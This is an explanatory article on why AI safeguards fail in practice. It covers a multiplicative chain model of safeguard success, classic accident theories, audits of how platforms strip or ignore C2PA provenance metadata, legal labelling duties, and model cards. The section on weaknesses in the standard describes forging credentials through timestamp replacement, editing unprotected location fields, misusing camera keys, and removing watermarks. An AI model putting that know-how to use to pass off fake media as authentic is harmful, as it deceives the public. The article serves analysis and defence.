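# Organisational failure points in AI safety measures

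## When a safeguard works but the organisation around it does not

Safeguards for artificial intelligence are measures that developers, companies and governments use to prevent, detect or limit harm from an AI system. They include labels on AI-generated images, documents that describe a model's limits and risks, incident reports, restrictions on what a program may access, and rules requiring a person to approve an action before a system carries it out. Developers tend to test these measures under favourable conditions, with the right settings and attentive people. In ordinary use, a safeguard depends on many more people and organisations, any of which can make it ineffective. For example, a platform may strip the label from a video, or an administrator may give a program more access than its task needs. Organisational failure points are the places where this happens, and better technology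 often cannot fix them.

The deployment pipeline is the sequence of people, companies and software that a model or its output passes through between the developer and the person affected. For example, one firm may train a model, another may build it into a hiring tool, and an employer may run that tool on job applicants. A link is a step in this sequence that must succeed for a safeguard to take effect. An organisational failure occurs when the technical part of a safeguard meets its specification, but the safeguard has no effect because people or firms did not supply what it needs.

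Sociologists often use a wider definition. Diane Vaughan (2024), in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, defines organisational failure as any event in or produced by a formal organisation that departs from design goals or normal expectations and has a suboptimal outcome. A badly written content filter would qualify, since an organisation wrote it. The narrower definition excludes the filter, which is necessary to decide whether to repair the software or the workplace.

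### Efficacy and effectiveness

Medicine has long distinguished efficacy, which is how well a treatment works under test conditions, from effectiveness, which is how well it works in ordinary use. *Tempering implementation optimism*, an article on health research, summarises the two as "can it work?" and "does it work in practice?" An efficacy study of a drug might take place in a hospital, with precise doses and professional oversight, while an effectiveness study would follow patients who have other illnesses, differ in how they live and receive only the usual medical supervision. *Efficacy, effectiveness, and behavior change trials in exercise research* emphasises adherence, with efficacy concerning the people who receive a treatment and effectiveness concerning everyone who is offered it. Most trials contain elements of both, so the difference is one of degree.

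Biology and patients' behaviour explain part of the gap, but *Understanding Variations in Relative Effectiveness* adds the health system as a cause. Whether patients keep to a treatment depends on how the system is organised and resourced, so a missed dose can be the clinic's failure as well as the patient's. Incentives also partly determine which patients get the treatment.

Contraception shows how much a safeguard's results can depend on the arrangements around it. *Global Contraceptive Failure Rates* analyses pooled surveys from 15 countries and puts the pregnancy rate in the first year of typical use at 0.3 per 100 for implants, 1.2 for intrauterine devices, and 6 to 9 for pills and condoms, which users must keep in stock and use correctly. *Three-Year Contraceptive Failure Rates During the HER Salt Lake Contraceptive Initiative* found a much smaller difference in a programme that handed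 out several months' supply free of charge. First-year failure there was 1.6 per 100 for short-acting methods and 1.0 for implants and intrauterine devices, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two sets of figures cover different populations and slightly different groupings of methods, so free supply cannot be credited with the whole improvement, but the pill itself was no more effective as a drug in Salt Lake City than elsewhere.

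### A test for telling the causes apart

Results from ordinary use rarely show why a safeguard failed. If it prevents no harm, the safeguard may be poor, or it may be sound but nobody carried it out, and the outcome figures look the same in both cases. For this reason, Brian Flay, who formalised the medical distinction between efficacy and effectiveness, held that efficacy must be proven before effectiveness can be meaningfully tested.

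The same logic can be used to test any safeguard that has failed. Investigators can list everything its designers assumed about its surroundings, such as staff with time to read, software that keeps data intact, and a manager with authority to stop a release. They can then run a trial with all of those conditions in place or, if that isn't possible, work out on paper what would happen. The failure was organisational if the safeguard works under those conditions, and technical if it does not.

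The toxic leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984 followed years of cost-cutting. According to *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, a 2004 paper by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the cuts included turning off the refrigeration, deferring maintenance and reducing the workforce. Turning off the refrigeration was an organisational failure in its simplest form, because managers could have fixed it by turning the system back on, without any redesign. Not every failure at Bhopal was organisational, however. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, also names flawed design among the reasons that the plant's many protections failed.

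Leveson's 2004 paper describes a technical failure at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water into the reactor. The programmers had instructions that, if any fault occurred in the plant, the software should leave all controls as they were and sound an alarm. When a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, the computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls. Catalyst had just entered the reactor and the flow of cooling water was only beginning to increase, so the flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the air. Full staffing and perfect maintenance would not have corrected the faulty instruction. The software lacked a rule that the water valve must always open before the catalyst valve.

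The reactor also shows why checking a safeguard against its specification is not enough. Every component, including the software, met its specification, but the specification was wrong. A similar design fault contributed to several major accidents, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators there commanded a valve to move, and their panel falsely indicated that it had, because the designers had wired the indicator to register power reaching the valve rather than the valve's position. The operators would have seen the same false signal however much time they had.

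Many real failures are partly technical and partly organisational. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) observes that designers often write work instructions for one task in isolation, while workers have several tasks under way at once. Even in nuclear power stations, operators repeatedly modify their instructions, and their violations look "quite rational" given the workload and the time available. Civil servants can even disrupt work without formally striking by following every rule. Such an instruction passes the test on paper because it would work for an operator with nothing else to do, but no plant employs such an operator. An AI system that required one employee to study and approve hundreds of actions an hour would have the same defect. The failure would be organisational because the employer had not provided enough attention, and technical because the design required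 more attention than any workplace has. Redesign is usually the more promising remedy in these mixed cases, because urging employees to follow the instructions does not give them more time.

### The chain formula

Health researchers have a method for locating such losses. *A systems approach to assessing complexity in health interventions* treats the success of a programme as the conditional probability of successive events: whether and where a patient reaches care, whether staff give the treatment properly, whether the patient adheres to it, and whether the treatment cures them. *malERA*, a research agenda for eliminating malaria, calls the accumulated loss "effectiveness decay" and draws it as a descending staircase. The staircase is meant to help planners find the step where a health system loses most and test remedies there.

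The same reasoning applies to a deployment pipeline. If a safeguard depends on *n* links, the chance that it has its intended effect is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the chance that a link succeeds, given that all the earlier links have held.

Suppose a developer runs software to detect people using its model for fraud. The model is built into another company's app, and the developer relies on that company, its customer, to suspend the offenders. The figures below are invented.

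| Link | Chance of success if earlier links held | Cases still on track, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's software detects the fraud | 0.95 | 950 |
| The alert reaches the customer company | 0.70 | 665 |
| The company routes it to someone responsible | 0.60 | 399 |
| That person reads it in time and judges it correctly | 0.80 | 319 |
| That person has the authority to suspend the account, and does | 0.50 | 160 |

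The safeguard stops about 16% of cases, even though its detector catches 95% and no single link looks hopeless. Raising the detector from 0.95 to 1.0 would lift the total to about 17%, or 8 more cases in every thousand. Raising the routing of alerts from 0.6 to 0.9 would lift it to about 24%, or 80 more cases in every thousand. Improving a link multiplies the total by the ratio of the link's new value to its old one, and a link that already works 95% of the time has almost no room to improve. A developer who reports only the detector's score is therefore reporting the least important number in this example. The formula does not include cost, and a weak link may be weak because it is expensive to fix.

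Multiplying the probabilities gives a misleading result unless each p is conditional on the earlier links, and organisations seldom measure them that way. Suppose an auditor examines routing and reading separately and finds that each works on 60% of days. Multiplying gives 36% as the share of days on which both work, but separate audits cannot show whether that is right. If both jobs fall to the same short-staffed team, they may fail on the same days, in which case the true figure is 60%. If their failures overlap as little as possible, it is 20%.

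A second safeguard also changes the calculation, because harm then gets through only if both fail. Two separate chains, each with a 16% chance of success, would together stop about 29% of cases. Companies rarely build two entirely separate chains. If a second detector has its own route to the customer company but its alerts then go to the same people through the same last three steps, the combined figure is only about 21%. Even a perfect detector could not raise it above 24%, the product of the three shared links. Safety engineers call a fault that disables several protections at once a common-mode failure, and Leveson notes in the 2026 paper that it can defeat redundancy even in older, simpler machinery. Backups can also introduce new faults. In flight tests of one experimental NASA aircraft with two versions of its control software, every software problem came from the part that managed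 the redundancy.

Finally, the formula leaves out how improving one link can change the others as people adjust. A more sensitive detector, for example, sends more alerts, and the person who reads them may start to skim.

### Four accounts of why organisations fail

The arithmetic shows where a loss occurs but does not explain it. For explanations, people who study AI safeguards can draw on research into accidents in aviation, medicine, nuclear power and space flight. Four accounts from that research have been especially influential.

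The best-known account of how accidents happen despite safeguards is the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model. An early version, *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990), traced disasters to many causes, "each one necessary but singly insufficient". A decade later, *Human error* (Reason, 2000) described a hazardous system as a stack of defensive layers. Some layers are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, and others are people or procedures. Each has holes, like a slice of cheese, and the holes keep opening, closing and moving. Harm usually occurs only when holes in many layers line up for a moment.

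Holes have two origins in this account. Active failures are the slips, mistakes and violations of people in direct contact with the system. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers, managers and the writers of procedures, and they may lie dormant for years. Some, such as understaffing and time pressure, provoke errors; others, such as untrustworthy alarms and unworkable procedures, are lasting weaknesses in the defences. Reason concluded that although nobody can foresee the exact form of the next slip, an organisation can find and remedy latent conditions before an accident.

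Under the Swiss cheese model of accidents, many weaknesses in an AI safeguard exist before anyone makes a mistake, in places an auditor can inspect, such as an alert queue with too few readers. Disciplining the reader who missed an alert would do little good, because the same circumstances would lead a replacement to make the same mistake.

*Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) discusses a disaster in which people had followed the procedures. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, when rubber seals called O-rings failed to contain hot gas in a booster rocket. A presidential commission found that managers under schedule pressure had overridden engineers' objections and violated internal rules. Vaughan set out to study this misconduct but found in the archives that the supposed violations complied with NASA's rules. For instance, the "waivers" that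 had angered the commission were signed documents recording an extra review.

The records showed a sequence that repeated over years. Engineers found seal damage after a flight and treated it as a sign of danger. They analysed it and, together with managers, reclassified it as an acceptable risk. After a successful flight, that judgement became a precedent that allowed the next decision to tolerate a little more damage. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. Formal review did not interrupt it. At the lowest tier of the pre-launch review, engineers brought thick packages of charts and argued for a day. By the top tier, the presentation was down to two pages and ten minutes, and no longer included the contradictory data. Outside safety regulators inspected infrequently and heard about a problem only if NASA's own engineers had classed it as serious.

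On this account, a safeguard may keep issuing warnings and staff may obey every rule while the level of warning that makes anyone act creeps upward. Penalties for breaking rules would do little about this, since nobody believes they are breaking one. The loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 suggested that NASA had not escaped this process. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the investigators' report echoed the Challenger findings. But Vaughan later compared NASA with American air traffic control, which also suffered from chronic underfunding and tight schedules, and found that the controllers had managed to maintain safety, so scarcity alone does not make the process inevitable.

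Rasmussen was more pessimistic about pressure. In his account, people work within three limits: economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe performance. Management pushes them away from economic failure, and their wish to save effort pushes them away from unacceptable workload. Both pressures move them towards unsafe performance without anyone having to decide to be unsafe. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, decisions about vessel design, cargo, passenger numbers, berths and schedules had all contributed. The people who made those decisions worked in different departments and organisations and could not see the whole situation.

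Rasmussen argued that court reports on Zeebrugge, Bhopal and Chernobyl showed a systematic migration towards accident under competitive pressure, not a coincidence of independent failures. This conflicts with any reading of the cheese model in which holes align by bad luck. Layered defences also contribute to the migration. When several protections overlap, breaching one has no visible effect, so nobody notices and the breach becomes normal practice. A safeguard that takes time every day but shows its value only in a rare emergency should therefore decay, and decay faster where staff believe that something else will catch the problem. In the chain formula, a link that scores 0.8 at launch may score lower two years later, and several links may decline together. Extra safety margin does not solve this, because people adapt to it and use it up. Rasmussen preferred to make the limits of safe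 operation visible to the people working near them, and thought safety campaigns counter the pressure only while they continue.

Leveson treats safety as a problem of control, like keeping a room at a set temperature. A controller, whether a person, a program or a regulator, needs four things: a goal, the ability to affect the system, a model of how the system behaves, and a way to find out its current state. Instructions must travel down from legislators through companies to operators, and information about the results must travel back up. As Rasmussen had already written, "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel." In Leveson's view, a safeguard fails when any of the four is missing at any level. For example, a developer that ships a safety feature but never learns whether its customers have turned it on has a goal and perhaps a good model, but no feedback.

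Leveson's 2004 paper rejects the picture of an accident as a chain of events for two main reasons. The first is that the choice of events is arbitrary. In 1995 an airliner crashed near Cali, Colombia, because a pilot had typed R instead of ROZO into the navigation computer. The difference between what the pilot intended and what the pilot typed could be explained by crew procedure, pilot error, inconsistent charts, the computer's design, airline training, the suppliers' failure to warn airlines or the lack of an international standard. Each explanation is logically complete, and investigators looking for someone to blame tend to stop at the pilot. The second reason is that some accidents, such as the one at the English reactor, contain no failed link, so making each component more reliable would not have prevented them.

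The objection about arbitrary choice is weaker against the chain formula than against accident reports, because the formula runs forwards from a safeguard to its intended effect, and the safeguard's purpose determines where the chain starts and ends. The objection about interactions still applies. A pipeline can do harm even when every listed link succeeds, if the list rests on a wrong idea of what makes the system safe. Leveson's position has since become more accommodating. The 2026 paper presents the control model as an extension of the older assumptions about failure, and keeps those assumptions for the accidents that component failures still cause.

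## Provenance metadata and where it is lost

Many large social media platforms promise to label AI-generated images and videos. They identify these files largely through provenance metadata, which is attached to a file and records where it came from and how it has changed. The most prominent format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose steering committee includes Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. C2PA records are known publicly as Content Credentials. A label appears only if the generator writes the metadata, the metadata stays in the file, and the platform reads it and displays the result. Audits since 2025 show that much of the loss happens after the generator has written the metadata.

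### How Content Credentials work

Suppose someone asks an image generator for a realistic picture of a flooded street. The generator's software first writes a set of assertions, or labelled statements about the file. C2PA's implementation guidance requires at least one assertion to record whether the software created the file from scratch or opened an existing one. Here, the software records a "created" action and adds the standard code for pictures produced by a trained model.

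Next, the software computes a hash, a short string derived from the file's bytes. Changing any of those bytes produces a different string. C2PA calls the hash a hard binding because it ties the record to one exact file. The calculation has to skip some bytes, including those that hold the record.

The company then signs the assertions and the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, and a digital certificate confirms whose key it is. C2PA calls the signed package a manifest, and the software normally embeds it in the image file. In simplified notation:

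h = H(x)

m = (A, h)

s = Sign(k, m)

Here x is the bytes the hash covers, A is the assertions, k is the secret key and s is the signature. To check a copy x′, a program called a validator confirms that the signature is genuine and that the signer's certificate is on a list of trusted signers. It then computes H(x′) and compares it with h. The signature check fails if someone has altered the assertions, and the hashes differ if someone has altered the picture.

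Editing software that supports the standard adds a new manifest for each significant change and lists the earlier version as an "ingredient", so the file builds up a history. A valid manifest shows who signed its statements and that the bytes it covers are unchanged, but the statements can still be false. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a manifest as "evidence of provenance when present and silent when absent". A missing manifest shows even less than a valid one, because most files never had a manifest and many others have lost theirs.

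C2PA expected manifests to go missing and designed a way to recover them. The generator can make small, invisible changes to the picture's pixels that form a watermark encoding an identifying number, and store a copy of the manifest in an online repository. If a copy of the picture later turns up without its manifest, software can decode the number and use it to look up the stored manifest. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) explains that a watermark holds less information than a manifest but can survive long enough to reconnect the picture to it.

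Software can also search the repository using a fingerprint, a code computed from the picture's general appearance, so the picture needs no hidden mark. The search returns near matches as well as exact ones, so C2PA recommends that a person check the result. Fingerprints also help detect forgery, because if an attacker copies a watermark from one picture to another, the second picture's fingerprint will not match the one in the stored manifest.

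### The route from generator to label

The company that runs the generator decides whether to write a manifest, and in which of its products. According to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), OpenAI attached Content Credentials to videos from its Sora app but not to those from a version of Sora for software developers. In March 2026 Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, found that Meta did not seem to add Content Credentials to images and videos from its meta.ai site, although Meta has a seat on the C2PA steering committee.

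When a user saves a picture, the makers of the app, browser and operating system determine whether the saved copy keeps its metadata. Mantzarlis (2025), in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*, found in a test that saving an AI-generated video on a laptop before uploading it elsewhere removed the metadata that many platforms rely on. Taking a screenshot has the same effect because it creates a new file without a manifest. Users can therefore remove metadata without intending to deceive anyone.

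Editing is another risk, and the user shares control over it with the maker of the editing software. Cropping also defeated the labels in Mantzarlis's tests. A program that supports C2PA would record the crop in a new manifest, but other programs may drop the old manifest or leave it attached to a picture that no longer matches the hash. C2PA advises against removing manifests completely, but its guidance is not binding, and it acknowledges that many publishers remove image metadata.

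Once a picture is uploaded, the platform controls every later step in the provenance chain. Platforms usually make their own copies of a picture at different sizes and qualities. Viewers may notice no change, but the bytes are different, so the hash in the original manifest no longer matches. A platform that wants to preserve the record therefore has to write and sign a new manifest declaring what it did to the file, as well as keeping the original.

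Many platforms read the metadata when a file arrives, before converting it. Their users may then see a label, but anyone who downloads the picture and posts it elsewhere passes on a copy without that metadata. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, downloaded files they had posted to four platforms and found that most of the original signals had disappeared. Only TikTok consistently added signals of its own to the downloaded files.

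Finally, the platform decides whether and where viewers see a label. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. Others put the label where few people look. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 10,722 posts and found that only 60% of the AI labels on Instagram and 82% on YouTube were directly visible. Viewers had to open the post's description to see the rest.

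### What the audits found

In October 2025, Washington Post reporters made one video with Sora, confirmed that the file contained Content Credentials naming OpenAI, and posted it to eight platforms with default settings. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, using a label inside the description that read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI. All eight platforms removed the Content Credentials. The test is strong evidence that removing credentials was normal practice, though one video cannot establish how often platforms label AI content.

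Indicator released a much larger audit the same month. Over three weeks, it published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the best rate at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos from its own in-app tool. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and told Indicator that labelling was a work in progress.

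For its second audit, in March 2026, Indicator created more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half, and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. The results also depended on the device Indicator used to upload the files, which suggests that some metadata was lost before the files reached the platforms.

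Rijsbosch and colleagues ran a later test on 21 September 2026. They generated 17 files with ten popular tools, posted them from a new account to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and checked for labels after 24 hours. YouTube accepted only the videos, so there were 59 uploads. The platforms labelled 36, or 61%: 14 of 17 on Instagram, 10 of 17 on TikTok, 7 of 17 on X and 5 of 8 on YouTube. Instagram did far better than in March. The two audits used different generators and the second was small, but a difference this large probably reflects a real improvement.

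These tests measure something close to efficacy, because the auditors used files from known generators and did not try to hide their origin. Rijsbosch and colleagues also studied ordinary use by collecting posts that matched search terms such as "war", "police" and "trump". Three of them examined a random sample of 400 posts by hand and identified 43 deepfakes, defined as realistic generated or manipulated content that could pass as authentic. Only 14 of these (33%) had one of the platform's AI labels. Some labels may have been added by creators, so the platforms' automatic systems labelled at most a third of the deepfakes, compared with 61% in the controlled test. The sample is small, and it cannot show whether the other creators stripped the marks, lost them by accident or used a generator that never added any.

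Creators' own labels account for about 42% of the total on Instagram and 37% on TikTok. Some studies have found that labelled posts attract less engagement, which gives creators a reason not to label them. Meta is now trying to change that incentive. *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Instagram is placing more of the responsibility for labelling on creators, and *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Facebook will limit the reach of unlabelled AI content. But Facebook can penalise a missing label only if it has some other way to recognise the content as AI-generated, so the threat is weakest for files that have lost their metadata. X has begun to work on that problem, and in November 2026 it was testing an automated way to detect and tag AI posts, according to *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*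 (Hutchinson, 2026).

### Valid marks that platforms do not read

Indicator's March audit shows how a mark can be present and correct but still have no effect. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC) maintains a metadata standard for news photographs that includes a field called Digital Source Type. All three generators in the audit used that field's vocabulary to label pictures as AI-made, but they put the label in different places. Meta AI wrote it as a plain tag in the file's photo metadata. OpenAI and Google put it inside a C2PA manifest, following different versions of the specification.

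The platforms differed just as much in which metadata they chose to read. The table shows their choices in March 2026, as IPTC inferred them from the results.

| Platform | Meta AI's plain tag | OpenAI's C2PA manifest | Google's C2PA manifest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Not read | Read | Read |
| Pinterest | Read | Read | Not read |
| Instagram | Read on some images | Not read | Not read |
| YouTube | Not read | Read | Not reported |
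| TikTok | Not read | Not reported | Not reported |

LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta. If each generator supplied about a third of the test files, that mismatch alone explains LinkedIn's 67% score. Pinterest also scored 67%, but because its software could not interpret the more complex statements in Google's manifests, even though it looked for both kinds of metadata.

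IPTC recommends that every generator write both the plain tag and the manifest. If Meta had also written a manifest, LinkedIn could have read it, and if Google had also written the plain tag, Pinterest could have read that. Both platforms might then have labelled nearly everything without changing their own software. The failure was organisational, because the marks would have worked if the firms had agreed on where to put them. No firm broke a rule, and each generator followed a recognised standard, but no company was responsible for making sure that the platforms could read the marks. Whether the platforms were unable or merely unwilling to read every format is disputed.

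Even with a shared format, some platforms fail to label files. In the September test by Rijsbosch and colleagues, 11 of the 17 files had a C2PA manifest that a public checking tool could verify. Instagram labelled all 11, which suggests that it had fixed the gap IPTC described in March. TikTok and X labelled 7 each, and YouTube labelled 3 of the 5 that were videos. TikTok missed both files from OpenAI, even though it names C2PA metadata as one of its detection methods and, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026), joined the coalition's steering committee in July. X labelled OpenAI's files but missed those from Adobe and from CapCut, a video editor. Outsiders cannot tell why, because X does not disclose its detection methods.

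Labelling can also get worse over time. YouTube labelled all of OpenAI's content in March but missed the OpenAI video in September. That video came from OpenAI's tools for developers, so a change at either company could have caused the miss. Claire Wardle, a communications researcher at Cornell University, told Indicator after its first audit that researchers and regulators "can't just assume that because something has been launched, it is working". When an AI company changes its generator's manifests, or a platform changes its upload software, labels can stop appearing without either company noticing. Someone has to keep testing each pair of generator and platform, and so far journalists and academics have done most of the public testing.

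### Weaknesses in the standard itself

Better coordination would not fix every problem with C2PA. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) carried out the first formal analysis of C2PA's core protocols, using mathematical models to work out what an attacker could do. They also tested validators and examined the programme that certifies C2PA products. They concluded that the system achieved neither of its stated security goals, which are to detect tampering with the credentials and to detect changes to the protected parts of the file.

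A trusted timestamp is supposed to show when someone signed a file, which matters if a photograph is evidence of a particular event. The timestamp protects the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. An attacker can therefore replace it with another, and validators display the new date without any warning.

Another weakness is that the hash does not cover every byte of the file. C2PA lets manufacturers exclude some metadata from protection so that people can delete private details later. Google's Pixel 10 Pro put location data in this unprotected area. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location recorded in one of its photographs, and a certified validator accepted the file and displayed the false location.

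The most serious problem involves stolen or misused keys. A photographer showed that a Nikon Z6 III camera could be made to sign an AI-generated image as if it were a photograph, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one certified validator still reported the signature as valid, while another reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. C2PA had made checking for revoked certificates optional because of privacy concerns, so a validator could comply with the specification and still accept a forgery. This is a technical failure, and the remedy is to change the specification.

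The certification programme also has an organisational weakness, because it relies largely on companies' own reports of compliance and nobody examines the product's functions or source code. Golaszewski and colleagues note that version 2.3 of the specification and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions. Version 2.4, which C2PA released in April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

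These weaknesses matter more when people treat a manifest as proof that a photograph is real than when someone wants to hide an AI image's origin, which they can do by taking a screenshot. A forged camera credential gives a fake picture false evidence of authenticity that a file stripped of its metadata would lack. For this reason, Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. The weaknesses do not explain the missing labels in the audits, because the auditors uploaded files with genuine marks.

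In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft, one of C2PA's founders, examined how much confidence the available methods justify when a company uses all of them. They considered a file with a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint, each linked to a stored copy of the manifest. Each check can succeed, fail or give an unclear result. Allowing for errors and known attacks, they identified 60 combinations of results that a validator might encounter. Only 20 justified high confidence that the file was the one the company had signed and that its provenance statements were unchanged.

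Those 20 combinations reduce to two situations. In one, the manifest is still attached, its signature is valid and the hash matches. In the other, the manifest is missing from the file, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file. A fingerprint alone never provides high confidence. The 20 in 60 is not a success rate, because some combinations are far more common than others. Young and colleagues expect most files to have no usable evidence until C2PA is more widespread.

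Young and colleagues also assume favourable conditions, in which the company generates and signs the file on secure servers and all the databases exist and refer to one another correctly. Cameras and other devices that sign files offline are easier to compromise, and the researchers consider high confidence possible for these devices only if the keys sit in secure hardware.

### How far watermarks repair the loss

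Watermarks survive some of the processing that destroys manifests. In the files that Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded from the platforms, the main exceptions to the general stripping were signals that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could detect. Google's tool looks for SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google embeds in content from its own AI products. EBU Spotlight, a site run by the European Broadcasting Union, warns that heavy compression, filters or edits can make SynthID hard to detect. It also found that the detector failed on a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image. Determined attackers can do more, and Young and colleagues cite research in which watermark removal was nearly perfect with little loss of quality.

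A recovered manifest is also weaker evidence than one that stayed attached, unless the file is otherwise unchanged. Suppose a platform removes the manifest from the flooded street picture and compresses the image. The watermark may survive and lead to the right record, but the hash will not match, because compression changed the bytes. Under the Microsoft analysis, this result is not among the 20 results that justify high confidence. A validator can show that the picture resembles one a generator signed, but it cannot rule out that someone has altered it since.

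Deciding whether to show such results to the public is difficult. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who uses an AI tool to make a trivial edit to a genuine photograph, so that the tool adds its watermark. A platform that checks only the watermark would then label the photograph as AI-generated and help to discredit a real event. Young and colleagues recommend that public tools display only high-confidence results by default, and that platforms clearly mark anything weaker. Following this advice strictly would mislead fewer people but leave many compressed AI images unlabelled. As a compromise, platforms could show the recovered manifest with a thumbnail of the original picture and the region that changed, so that viewers can judge how much the edit matters.

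Even with a perfect watermark, organisations would still have to do most of the work. The generator has to store the manifest and keep the repository running. The platform has to obtain a decoder for each watermark it wants to recognise, run it on uploads, query the repository and display what it finds. C2PA has published a common method for these queries, but platforms still have to adopt it. Watermark recovery therefore restores manifests that files have lost, but it does not help when a platform does not look for watermarks or chooses not to show what it finds.

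Access to decoders has improved but is still uneven. In October 2025, OpenAI's detector for Sora's hidden marks was for internal use only. By September 2026, the company offered a public verification tool for images, and Google had built SynthID detection into Gemini, Chrome and Search. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports an August 2026 search by Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS for public detectors from 13 large providers. Seven appeared to have none, and only one of the other six had a detector that correctly identified every test image from its own generator. Publishing a detector also helps attackers, who can test altered copies against it until one goes undetected. Young and colleagues recommend precautions such as using several watermarks or different secret keys.

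### Legal duties on generators and platforms

The European Union places its clearest duty on the companies that provide generators. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires them to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format and to make the output detectable as AI-generated, as far as is technically feasible. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July, gave providers of systems that were on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to comply, as the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains. Companies that violate the duty risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher.

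The grace period did not apply to the Act's other transparency rules, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Since 2 August, deployers who use AI to make deepfakes have had to disclose visibly that they used it. The rule exempts individuals acting in a purely personal capacity, who may be a large share of the people who post deepfakes. A voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission has assessed as adequate, gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the marking and labelling rules.

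European law is less definite about what platforms must do with the marks. The Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as threats to elections. It lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure but does not make them compulsory. The Commission's election guidelines also recommend that labels stay with content when users reshare it. A company that provides a generator could therefore fulfil its duty under the AI Act, and a platform could then remove the mark on upload without necessarily breaking the law.

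California's law goes further by covering platforms as well as generators. Since 2 August 2026, it has required providers of generators with more than a million monthly users to offer a free tool for detecting their own content, include a hidden disclosure in that content, and offer users a visible one. From 1 January 2027, California's *AI Transparency Act* (2025) will require large online platforms to detect provenance data that complies with widely adopted specifications. Platforms will also have to show users when that data reliably indicates AI generation, let them inspect it, and retain it where technically feasible.

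The platform rules cover the metadata losses that the audits recorded at upload, reading and display, but not losses when a user saves a file on a laptop or crops it in ordinary editing software. Some of the legal language also goes beyond what the technology can do. California asks for disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" to the extent technically feasible, but Young and colleagues report that novices can remove visible marks and skilled attackers can remove hidden ones.

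Young and colleagues are also concerned about the phrase "widely adopted specifications", which could cover plain IPTC tags as well as signed manifests. Platforms that read both would have fewer of the mismatches that left so many posts unlabelled in March. But anyone can edit a plain tag, so a platform that treated the two as equally reliable could put an AI label on a genuine photograph because someone had changed one line of its metadata.

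## Model cards, from the developer who writes them to the deployer who should read them

A model card is a document that explains what a developer built an AI model for, how the model performed in tests, and where it is likely to fail. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* in 2019, while at Google. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to nutrition labels on food and datasheets for electronics. Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download, displays each model's card on the model's page, so most large studies of model cards use Hugging Face data. A system card gives the same information for a whole product, such as a chatbot and its filters.

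A model card protects people only if several organisations do their part. Suppose a developer finds that a model for sorting patients' messages by urgency often misjudges messages in Spanish. The developer has to record this in the card, and other developers who copy and adapt the model have to keep the warning. A deployer, such as a hospital, then has to read the warning and act on it, perhaps by asking a nurse to sort the Spanish messages. Researchers know a good deal about what developers write in cards. To measure what information copies keep, they have mainly tracked licence terms, and they know little about what deployers do with cards.

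### What developers write

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run or modify it. Of the 500, 498 (99.6%) had a card, but only 376 (75.2%) had any safety-specific field and 106 (21.2%) referred to an acceptable use policy, which lists the uses a developer prohibits.

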